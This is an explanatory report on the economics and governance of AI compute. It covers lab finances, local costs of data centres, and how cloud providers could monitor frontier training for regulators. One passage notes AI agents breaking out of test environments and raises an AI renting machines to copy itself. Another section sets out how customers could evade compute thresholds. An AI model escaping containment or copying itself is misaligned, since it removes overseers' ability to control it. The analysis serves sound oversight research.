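| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue, years 1 and 2 | Cash left, year 1 | Cash left, year 2 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as planned | $120 billion, $240 billion | $9 billion | $33 billion | $42 billion |
| 50%, half the planned rate | $90 billion, $135 billion | −$15 billion | −$51 billion | −$66 billion |
| None | $60 billion, $60 billion | −$39 billion | −$111 billion | −$150 billion |

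This lab needs revenue to grow by about 82% a year to break even. At 50% growth, which would be exceptional for almost any other company, it would face a $66 billion shortfall.

The assumptions resemble Anthropic's financial position but don't match it exactly. Anthropic's compute bill was about 58% of revenue in the third quarter, and partner fees and marketing were about 19% in the first half of the year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to cover the shortfall in the middle row twice but not quite enough to last two years without growth. It could also borrow up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), though some of that funding depends on conditions it might not meet in a slump.

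A real lab would have more options than the one in the example. It could rent surplus machines to others, end some contracts and stop signing new ones. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so cutting new orders would take about that long to lower its bills much. Renting out surplus machines would raise much less if demand fell across the whole industry than if one lab lost customers to another.

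### Central banks' warnings

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched. In December it cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as loans. Losses can spread further when more lenders are involved.

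In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared the AI boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. He thought a crash was less likely to damage the whole financial system because companies weren't paying for the expansion with debt. In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, could take 0.4 percentage points off world growth that year. The same month, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote that companies were shifting from cash to debt to fund AI investment, including more lending by private funds.

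Gourinchas's reassurance is weaker now that hyperscalers have sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months and chip-leasing companies have arranged nearly $100 billion of financing. By October 2026, the cost of insuring Meta's debt against default had reached a record high, and interest rates on the bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies were rising. Tunguz reports that the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt doubled within a month to 0.82% of the amount insured, also a record. At that price, investors consider a default more likely than before but still very unlikely.

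### Evidence that the demand is real

AWS sales rose 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, to $46 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, partly because Google now sells TPUs, and Azure's revenue rose 48%. AWS had an operating profit of $17.8 billion for the quarter and Google Cloud $11.1 billion, while Microsoft as a whole made $45.9 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

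Most of this revenue doesn't come from AI, at least at Amazon. Business Today's *The AI reality check* (2026) puts AI at about 15% of AWS revenue in the second quarter. MZ (2026), who spent nine years at Microsoft signing large Azure contracts, doubts that two labs could explain the growth of such a large industry. Amazon's figures support this. Jefferies expected the two labs to provide 12–18% of AWS revenue in the third quarter, which would leave $38 billion to $40 billion from everyone else. AWS's total revenue a year earlier, including the labs, was about $33 billion, so revenue from other customers would have grown by at least 14–23%.

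Google is a less comforting example, since the same two labs provided nearly half of its cloud platform's revenue. At every provider, spending also takes years to be fully reflected in profits, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). Spread evenly over six years, that would cost $24.5 billion a year, about a third of AWS's current operating profit. Some of this cost is already in its accounts, but much of it isn't.

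If demand fell short, the largest companies, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, could probably survive because they would still have profitable businesses and could build less. Neoclouds and independent labs have less to fall back on. Data-centre companies have told investors that they may slow their spending if necessary, NDTV Profit reports, but they can't stop at once. Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

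### What a bust would do to AI development

A fall in spending would slow the growth of compute much more than it would shrink the existing stock. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, so that two-thirds of it is new. If spending then halves while each dollar buys 49% more compute, the next year's purchases add about three-quarters as much compute as the previous year's, and the stock grows by about half instead of tripling again. Frontier training runs would probably stop growing fivefold a year, and progress would slow roughly as the earlier estimates suggest.

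Existing machines would become cheaper to rent, because a provider that has already paid for a chip gains by renting it out at any price that covers electricity and upkeep. Universities, start-ups and developers of open models might therefore get compute they can't afford today. The benefit wouldn't last as long as that of the cheap fibre-optic cable left over from the dot-com boom, because chips become outdated sooner. In the third quarter, 75% of Microsoft's capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. If new chips keep offering 49% more performance per dollar each year, a three-year-old chip is worth at most about 30% of what it cost.

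Labs would probably cut research before the services that bring in money, since Anthropic already earns more from serving customers than it spends on serving them. But if a lab had fixed contracts and couldn't cancel or rent out its machines, it might as well continue its experiments until it ran out of cash.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab could rely on their parent companies. An independent lab that couldn't pay might have to sell itself or give more of its shares to the cloud companies and chip makers it owed. Some of those suppliers already hold notes that convert into shares. Under certain conditions, Broadcom's notes convert into Anthropic shares at 85% of the market price, so a lower share price would give Broadcom a larger part of the company for the same debt. A bust could therefore leave fewer independent labs and give the largest infrastructure companies more control over those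 that remained.

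## What does the expansion cost the places that host it?

People who live near the data centres, or buy electricity from the same grid, can end up paying for the build-out even when it succeeds, whereas shareholders and lenders lose money only if demand for AI falls short.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of world consumption, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI*, which summarises International Energy Agency (IEA) figures. Consumption grew 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand.

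The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity consumption over those five years, after a 50% rise in 2025. If they caused all of the 70 TWh increase in data centre consumption in 2025, they went from 140 to 210 TWh, which would be at most 43% of the total. If other data centres grew too, the share was smaller. Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips need over 10 GW suggests a lower share, since 10 GW running all year would use 88 TWh, or 18%.

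A constant load of one gigawatt uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh a year,

about a fifth of what New York City consumes. A real data centre of that size uses somewhat less, because its servers are not always busy.

This demand is spread unevenly, which world averages don't show. Data centres already use 4 to 5% of American electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects 9 to 17% by 2030, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed projects in Britain could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Many proposed projects will never be built, though, and grid planners have trouble telling which.

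### Why other customers' bills can rise

Electricity customers share the cost of power lines and plants. A new data centre can shrink everyone's share or increase it, depending on how much the grid has to build. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 5 cents of those costs. A 1 GW data centre then joins and pays the same rate as everyone else:

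| New fixed costs per year | Data centre's yearly use | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.76 TWh | 3.5 cents |
| $438 million | 8.76 TWh | 5.0 cents |
| $600 million | 8.76 TWh | 5.6 cents |
| $438 million | 4.38 TWh, half of what the utility planned for | 5.9 cents |

The risk in the last row is real. The IEA warns that data centres often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first and add servers gradually, while the utility has to build for the full capacity requested.

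Bills can also rise through capacity auctions. PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. It pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts how much capacity it will need, buys that amount at auction, and pays every winning plant in an area the same price per megawatt. If data centres push that price up, other customers also pay more for the capacity that serves them.

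In July 2026, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 MW for the year starting in June 2028, at the highest price that federal regulators allow. That was $325 per megawatt per day, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, so the total cost is

138,318 × $325 × 365 ≈ $16.4 billion.

BTW Media reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of this, or 38%, to data centres. The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the total from the last four main auctions, or 46%, to them. Divided equally among PJM's residents, $6.3 billion would be about $94 each for the year, though businesses and the data centres pay part of it.

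PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so customers may also pay for capacity meant for data centres that never open. In the previous auction, PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of a 5,250 MW increase in forecast peak demand to data centres.

The capacity price would probably have been higher without the cap, which PJM arranged with the states' governors. But the cap doesn't add generating capacity, and the July auction fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability target, the second shortfall in a row. Even the capped price is high by past standards. Utility Dive quotes an estimate that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028. Households are affected less because capacity is only part of their bill. PJM expected an earlier auction, for 2026–27, to add 1.5 to 5% to some customers' bills, according to Energy Central's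 *PJM's latest capacity auction*.

Elsewhere, data centres seem to be lowering bills. Alabama Power has applied to cut its customers' rates by $160 million in 2027, about $100 per customer, and gives new revenue from large data centres as the main reason. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by Life:Powered, an advocacy group that favours gas, coal and nuclear power, describes the case. It also notes that California and New York had the largest price increases while their total demand fell. Comparisons between states are weak evidence, because electricity prices depend on many things besides data centres. The Alabama filing is better evidence, although it relies on revenue the company has not yet collected.

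The cases of PJM and Alabama both fit the IEA's explanation that extra demand lowers prices where a grid has spare capacity and raises them where supply is tight. PJM can't buy all the capacity it wants even at the maximum price, so its supply is clearly tight.

### Turbines, noise and water around Memphis

SpaceXAI's Colossus data centres are the best-documented case of what can happen when a company won't wait for grid power, although SpaceXAI isn't a hyperscaler.

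In 2024, xAI (as the company was then called) brought portable gas turbines to Colossus 1, in South Memphis, without air permits. TIME reported that there were 35. In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines, and the rest were removed. By then the company was installing more across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. Scientific American reported that Mississippi's environmental regulator counted 46 there in May 2026 and 69 by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW.

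The Southern Environmental Law Center calculated that the turbines at xAI's Southaven site, which then numbered 59, would release 7 to 8 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Tennessee's largest coal plant released 9.4 million in 2023. According to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution*, xAI's own emissions data imply that the turbines would also release about 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with 3,921 from the coal plant. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The law center represents the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that is suing xAI, and its carbon estimate assumes that the turbines run all the time. Running them half the time would cut the estimate to 3.5 to 4 million tons.

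Wind spreads the gases from a chimney, so measuring emissions doesn't show what the neighbours breathe. University of Tennessee researchers who studied satellite data for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis rose 3% after June 2024, while the peak level close to the site rose 79%. Taylor Logsdon, a Southaven resident, installed monitors that recorded fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time over four months, but they couldn't measure how much came from the turbines. The noise is easier to trace, and an acoustics firm reported in March that the plant's low-frequency noise could be 4 to 16 times as loud as a quiet suburb's usual background, depending on distance.

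Mississippi let the turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 data centre run without air permits for up to a year because they sat on trailers. The NAACP sued in April, arguing that dozens of them working together are a power plant. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because federal agencies, including the Pentagon, rely on AI tools. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. That removes xAI's main defence, but the court has not yet ruled that the company broke the law or ordered it to switch off any turbines.

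Water use depends on how a data centre gets rid of heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.45 million joules, so a 1 GW site that cooled itself entirely by evaporation would need

10^9 ÷ (2.45 × 10^6) ≈ 408 kilograms a second,

or about 9 million US gallons a day. Closed-loop systems that release the heat to the air use very little water, but they generally need more electricity. A single number for "AI's water use" is therefore not much help to a town that wants to know what one building will take.

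In Memphis, xAI promised to build a plant that would supply its cooling systems with recycled wastewater. City officials never got a binding agreement, and construction stopped with the plant partly finished. A local water group told the city council that finishing it would cost another $100 million. Scientific American calculates that this is less than three days of Anthropic's payments for Colossus. xAI says work could restart in early 2027.

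### Pauses and votes

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on large new data centres in July 2026. Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month pause that spring, but the governor vetoed it. Counties and cities have often acted faster than states.

The Texas pause matters more because so many companies want to build there. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's main grid and stopped new connections until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that requests to join the grid came to 474 GW, more than five times its record demand, and that about 90% were from data centres. The head of the state's utility commission has said that much of this demand will never arrive. In September the grid operator, ERCOT, provisionally placed only 66.4 GW of projects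 in its top tier.

Abbott added a pause on environmental permits on 21 September, but it ended in mid-November, weeks before the audit was due. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT was due to report the audit results by 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later. Residents may not learn much about individual sites, because only six developers had agreed by 3 December to let ERCOT publish their answers on energy, water and noise. ERCOT had asked the developers of more than 400 projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

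The Texas pause is meant to protect the grid, but it may not cover data centres that generate all their own power and stay off the grid. It could therefore give developers another reason to build gas plants on site, which could put more turbines next to people's homes. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that, to be reliable, these plants need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand.

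In the elections of 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). About 77% of votes were for restrictions, a share also reported in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Ohio alone passed 21 of the measures. Many are narrower than the bans some headlines described. Several apply only above a threshold such as 25 MW, or for a period such as 180 days. A 25 MW cap still rules out any AI data centre on the scale that frontier labs now want. One Kansas measure bans, for ten years, sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would exceed that limit at about 11 MW.

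Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott and takes office on 19 January 2027, promised to stop new data centres until Texas passes laws to protect residents. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) reports that she can extend a pause largely on her own, but ending the industry's tax breaks will probably need votes from Republicans, who still control the state senate. The effect on computing capacity may take years to appear, because about 25 GW of projects are already under construction in Texas, according to an analysis in Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, and Hinojosa has suggested that she would leave permitted projects alone. Limits on new sites also make existing ones more valuable, so companies that already hold land, permits and power could benefit.

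### Which remedies have worked?

The most direct remedy for higher bills is to make large users pay for what they require. A 2025 Texas law makes them pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. A standard contract proposed in November, which Texas has not yet adopted, would also base their minimum bills on the peak demand they signed up for, so a data centre that reserved 1 GW and used half of it couldn't leave other customers with the rest of the cost. Alabama's proposed rate cut is the best sign so far that such terms can work. But charging a data centre for its own power line doesn't stop a capacity auction from raising the price for everyone, so PJM's market monitor wants new data centres to bring their own generation or to have PJM buy it for them separately, under 15-year contracts.

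Companies' promises have a poor record around Memphis, where the voluntarily promised water plant is unfinished. In March 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which AI companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and to pay for related grid upgrades, but it has no means of enforcement. xAI signed it and has built its own power supply, which may have spared some electricity customers a cost but exposed neighbours to exhaust and noise.

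Flexible demand looks promising on paper. Power plants and lines have to be large enough for the few hours when demand peaks, so a data centre that switches off during those hours needs much less new capacity. At PJM's latest price, a year of capacity for 1 GW costs

1,000 MW × $325 × 365 ≈ $119 million.

The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $1.1 million to $1.4 million an hour for a 1 GW site. If switching off at peak times saved the owner the whole capacity charge, it would be worthwhile as long as the site was off for no more than about 90 to 100 hours a year. A month's delay in opening would cost the same site $0.8 billion to $1 billion. Developers would therefore gain far more from flexibility if grid operators connected them sooner in return, as the IEA recommends. The 2025 Texas law requires large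 users to accept being cut off in an emergency, but this rule has hardly been tested because most new connections are on hold.

In Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is finishing a large AI campus, sales tax revenue through May ran 34% ahead of the previous year (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Oracle's representatives expect the city to collect about $30 million a year even after a tax break. They also promise 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. Rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%, so tenants may be worse off even as the city's budget improves. To direct money to the people most affected, Memphis reserves a quarter of the property tax from SpaceXAI's facilities, up to $100 million, for projects within five miles of two of them.

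New clean power will take longest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed deals for nuclear power by early 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), but a contract for a future reactor cuts no emissions until the reactor runs. The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of global electricity-sector emissions. Fuel burned for other uses will affect the climate much more, but it matters a great deal to Southaven residents that the permanent plant replacing the trailers will also burn gas.

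## What could a cloud provider detect and stop on a regulator's behalf?

A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many they rent and for how long, and it can switch the chips off. Voters and utility commissions can influence where a data centre is built and who pays for its power, but they have little say in what customers run there. Some researchers therefore want governments to enforce rules on frontier labs through cloud providers, much as they fight money laundering through banks.

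### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody steals a model or disables a service. As a record keeper, it stores information about who its customers are and how much compute they use. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they say. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off compute for customers that break the rules. Airlines similarly maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and can refuse boarding.

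A provider could keep most of its records to itself until it received a warrant or suspected a violation, and automatically report only very large training runs to the government. The proposal covers customers only if they have enough compute to build or run frontier models. It also covers companies that use their own machines, because Google or Meta could otherwise avoid it by calling their labs' work internal.

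*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had already proposed part of this system. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify clients' identities before serving them. Under the proposed scheme, the US government would set a threshold in total computing operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into operations, look for fraud, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the United States would encourage other countries to adopt matching rules.

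Egan and Heim also wanted to close a gap in export controls. In 2023, Chinese companies could use the cloud to rent American chips they weren't allowed to buy. A cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, which a seller can't do once it has shipped a chip abroad. Egan and Heim therefore preferred monitoring to a blanket ban, which they thought would drive customers to providers outside American oversight.

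Identity checks might also stop an AI model from renting machines to copy itself, because the renter would have to be a real person or company. Such self-copying took up only a footnote in 2023, but it seems less remote after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in 2026.

### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal without reading its customers' data:

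| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, log-in locations | Yes | Who the customer is | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | How hard the chips are working, and probably on what kind of task | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
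| Activity of each chip and its memory | At some providers | The same, more precisely | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data and test results | No | What the model is and what it can do | The provider can't check |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect this kind of technical data to improve their service. A provider sees less when a customer rents whole machines and runs all of its own software on them, though the provider still controls the network.

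The last row of the table shows a serious limitation, which is that a provider can't tell from power use whether a lab trained its model on dangerous biological data or carried out a safety test that the law required. Confidential computing, which protects a model's weights while a chip is using them, might eventually help. The protected hardware could certify that a particular test ran on a particular model, and what the result was, without revealing anything else. Developers haven't yet proven that this works in everyday use. Until they do, confidential computing mostly makes oversight harder, because it also hides the customer's work from the provider.

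Identity is easier to check, though customers can also fake it more easily. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, such as finding out who ultimately owns a company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such checks as an established method of medium effectiveness. They can uncover a hidden owner before a sale, but they can't show what the buyer does afterwards. Comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known line of business is even less effective. But a cloud provider has far fewer customers to investigate than a bank does, because very few companies rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

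### Counting the compute

The amount of compute a customer uses is

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips,

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the customer's software achieves. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its speed on 8-bit numbers. If a customer runs 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the total is

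10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is just above 10^26, the threshold in a California law and a since-revoked US executive order, and about ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

The bill shows how many chips the customer used and for how many hours, but not their utilisation, so a provider can calculate only an upper limit on the computation from it. If every chip had worked on 8-bit numbers at full speed, this customer would have used 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the true figure. Measurements of power use or chip activity can make the estimate more accurate.

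Now suppose the customer splits the same run equally over five providers, with 20,000 chips at each:

| Threshold | Whole run: 1.04 × 10^26 | Actual use at each provider: 2.1 × 10^25 | Ceiling from each provider's bill: 1.03 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (a proposed international limit) | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| 10^25 (European Union) | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| 10^26 (California) | Crossed | Not crossed | Just crossed |

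Each provider would measure enough use to pass the European threshold but not the Californian one. A rule based on the ceiling would catch the customer at all five providers, but would also flag many customers that had used far less than they could have. Heim and colleagues recommend watching the speed of use as well as the total. At this customer's pace, each fifth of the run would reach 10^26 in about 145 days, so a provider could alert the regulator long before then.

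A customer's total compute is also only an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because labs use much of their compute for experiments and for serving users. For the largest labs, the total is useless as a warning. If OpenAI had used about 870,000 H100-equivalents, half of its end-2025 fleet, for research at a third of the 16-bit speed given above, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP about every four days. To identify a large training run, a provider has to know what kind of work the chips are doing.

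### Telling training from other work

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular bursts, with little traffic to the internet. A service that answers users' requests exchanges much more data with the internet, and its load rises and falls with demand.

The best-known test of whether software can recognise such patterns used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Other researchers had similar success with different kinds of high-performance computing, sometimes using only power data.

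These conditions were easier than those in a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers, and they used only a few kinds of hardware setup. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that nobody had systematically tested the accuracy of such classifiers against customers who disguised their work. Ansari considers the method ready for use with cooperative customers but thinks it needs more engineering before it can work against uncooperative ones.

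Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training runs it must report, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the 980 other jobs, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct. At 99.5% accuracy, about 80% of them would be correct.

A provider could reduce false alarms by asking customers with very large clusters to declare what they plan to run. The software would then check the declaration, and staff would investigate any mismatches. Heim and colleagues propose roughly this procedure. A false declaration would also give a regulator something definite to punish.

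The patterns will change as training methods do. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each problem, which probably makes part of the training look like ordinary use. Providers would have to keep updating their classifiers and would need labs' help to get examples of the newest methods.

### Stopping a customer

Providers can easily suspend an account, and routinely do. They can also slow a customer down, give it fewer chips or stop a single job. They can't block a particular model on rented machines, because they don't know which model is running. They have more control on a platform such as Amazon's Bedrock, where they run the model themselves.

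The damage from a mistaken shutdown depends on what the provider interrupts. A one-day halt in training loses about a day of machine time, because the lab can resume from its last saved copy of the model. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 145 MW, and at Cleanview's estimate of what an AI data centre earns, leaving them idle for a day would cost $4 million to $5 million, which a frontier lab could afford. Cutting off the machines that serve a lab's users would do much wider harm, because every business that relied on the model would lose it at once.

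Acting before training starts is therefore safer. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to hand over a very large cluster until the lab proved that it had notified the government. The provider would only have to check a document, and no running service would be at risk.

### Work spread over several providers or sites

A customer that wants to stay below a threshold can divide its work among several clouds, as money launderers divide large deposits into small ones. But honest labs such as Anthropic also use several clouds, so a provider can't treat the use of other clouds as a sign of evasion.

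One remedy is for providers to compare records. Competition law makes this awkward, because a lab's orders reveal its plans and the providers compete with one another and sometimes with the lab. Egan and Heim want the government to explain what providers may share. It would be simpler for each provider to report to the regulator, which could add up the figures. Every provider would need to identify the customer in the same way, including its subsidiaries and anyone who rents on its behalf.

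Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting difficult. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest runs, a developer would have to split a next-generation run across more than ten providers to hide it, and few companies can supply clusters of that size. The argument is weaker for a run only slightly above the threshold, since the customer in the example could stay below 10^26 at each provider by using two.

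A developer could also avoid cloud providers by spreading its own chips over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this with recent training methods that let distant machines exchange data much less often. Rahman concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without any site large enough to need registration under current proposals. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

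However, the cost rises steeply with scale. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost under $2 million for a 10^24 FLOP training run and almost $4 billion for a 10^26 FLOP run. The larger run would produce a model only about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of the compute. The largest published run of this kind used about 200 times less compute than 10^26 FLOP, so the higher estimates extrapolate far beyond it. Rahman considers the general conclusion sound but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

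This is a serious problem for rules that rely on finding large clusters, and know-your-customer checks can't solve it because a developer that owns its chips isn't a cloud customer. Rahman prefers to track the chips themselves and encourage whistleblowers. But the finding has little bearing on the leading labs as they operate today. They have announced contracts for gigawatts of capacity, employ thousands of people who might report a secret project, and would lose efficiency by scattering their machines. Cloud oversight can cover these labs even if it misses a smaller developer that is willing to pay much more to stay hidden.

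### Abilities gained after training

A provider that looks only for large training runs will miss the abilities that a finished model gains from longer reasoning, repeated attempts or better tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds in European law and in the former US order count training compute but not the compute used to run a model.

Harmful use may also be small by a cloud provider's standards. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate how many copies of a model a lab could run, one H100 supports about ten. Running 10,000 copies would therefore take about 1,000 chips, an amount that many legitimate businesses rent. Over 30 days, those chips would perform 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 400 times less than the Californian threshold.

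Goemans and colleagues consider several ways a provider could detect misuse at this stage. It could look for unusual surges in compute use. Where it runs the model itself, it could also scan requests automatically and keep records only when there was strong evidence of misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. They think these methods are most promising in combination. If an account showed both a surge and a suspicious request, staff might have grounds to look more closely, unless the customer had a legitimate reason, such as being a verified security company doing its normal work.

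They also doubt that dangerous uses will always need enough compute to stand out, and that scanning on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially practical. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would have to do the scanning. That gives them a reason to stress the difficulties, but it also means they understand those difficulties well.

Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models and found that commercial versions of the underlying technology already existed for fifteen. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. He judged none adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. The ratings depend partly on judgement, and a second assessor who checked seven agreed exactly on five.

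### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken every control that depends on the developer. Once someone has downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards through further training, and the developer can't cut them off. A cloud provider can't cut them off either if they run the model on their own computer.

No rule for cloud providers can reach a small model on a private computer, but providers matter more when someone wants to run a large open model at scale. A single copy of Kimi K3 needs the memory of about 35 H100s, and few people own that many. Even if a customer removes the model's built-in limits through further training, the provider still controls the customer's account and may be the only company able to intervene. However, it would first have to notice the misuse, and it can't see which model a customer is running on rented machines.

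### Privacy and the US Constitution

Labs and other businesses put valuable secrets on rented machines because providers promise not to look at them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and hold the keys themselves. Amazon's confidential computing system prevents Amazon staff from reading what a customer is processing.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines how far the US government could override those promises. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally restrict private companies, but a court may treat a company as the government's agent if it searches a customer's files only because officials require it to. Customers have a much weaker claim to privacy over records they necessarily share with the provider, such as how many chips they rent, than over data they have encrypted.

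Providers might have their own objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Lu argues that this limit probably covers an order to write software that breaks a provider's own encryption, since courts can treat code as expression. An order to report opinions could raise the same objection. For example, a rule that the Commerce Department drafted in 2024 would have required providers to report when foreign customers trained large models with abilities that could help hackers, but it didn't explain how to judge those abilities.

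Lu wrote this analysis as a law student, and courts may disagree with parts of it. Still, it gives regulators a practical reason to ask providers for measurements and make the judgements themselves. For example, a provider can report that a customer used 20,000 chips for 30 days at a steady rate, and the regulator can decide whether that amounts to a dangerous training run.

Most of what Heim and colleagues propose would stay within these limits because it relies on information that providers already collect. It would also apply mainly to a few large companies, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Scanning what users write to a finished model is much more intrusive because it could affect millions of people.

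Foreign customers raise a separate problem. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government instead of to Washington. Without such an arrangement, customers might move to providers in countries with fewer rules.

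### A provider that polices its own lab

In frontier AI, the provider and the customer are often the same company or part of the same group, whereas the banking comparison assumes they are separate companies with different interests. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' machines, and SpaceXAI has its own data centres. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, these three had about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the five leading labs, so more than half of that compute had no independent provider to monitor it.

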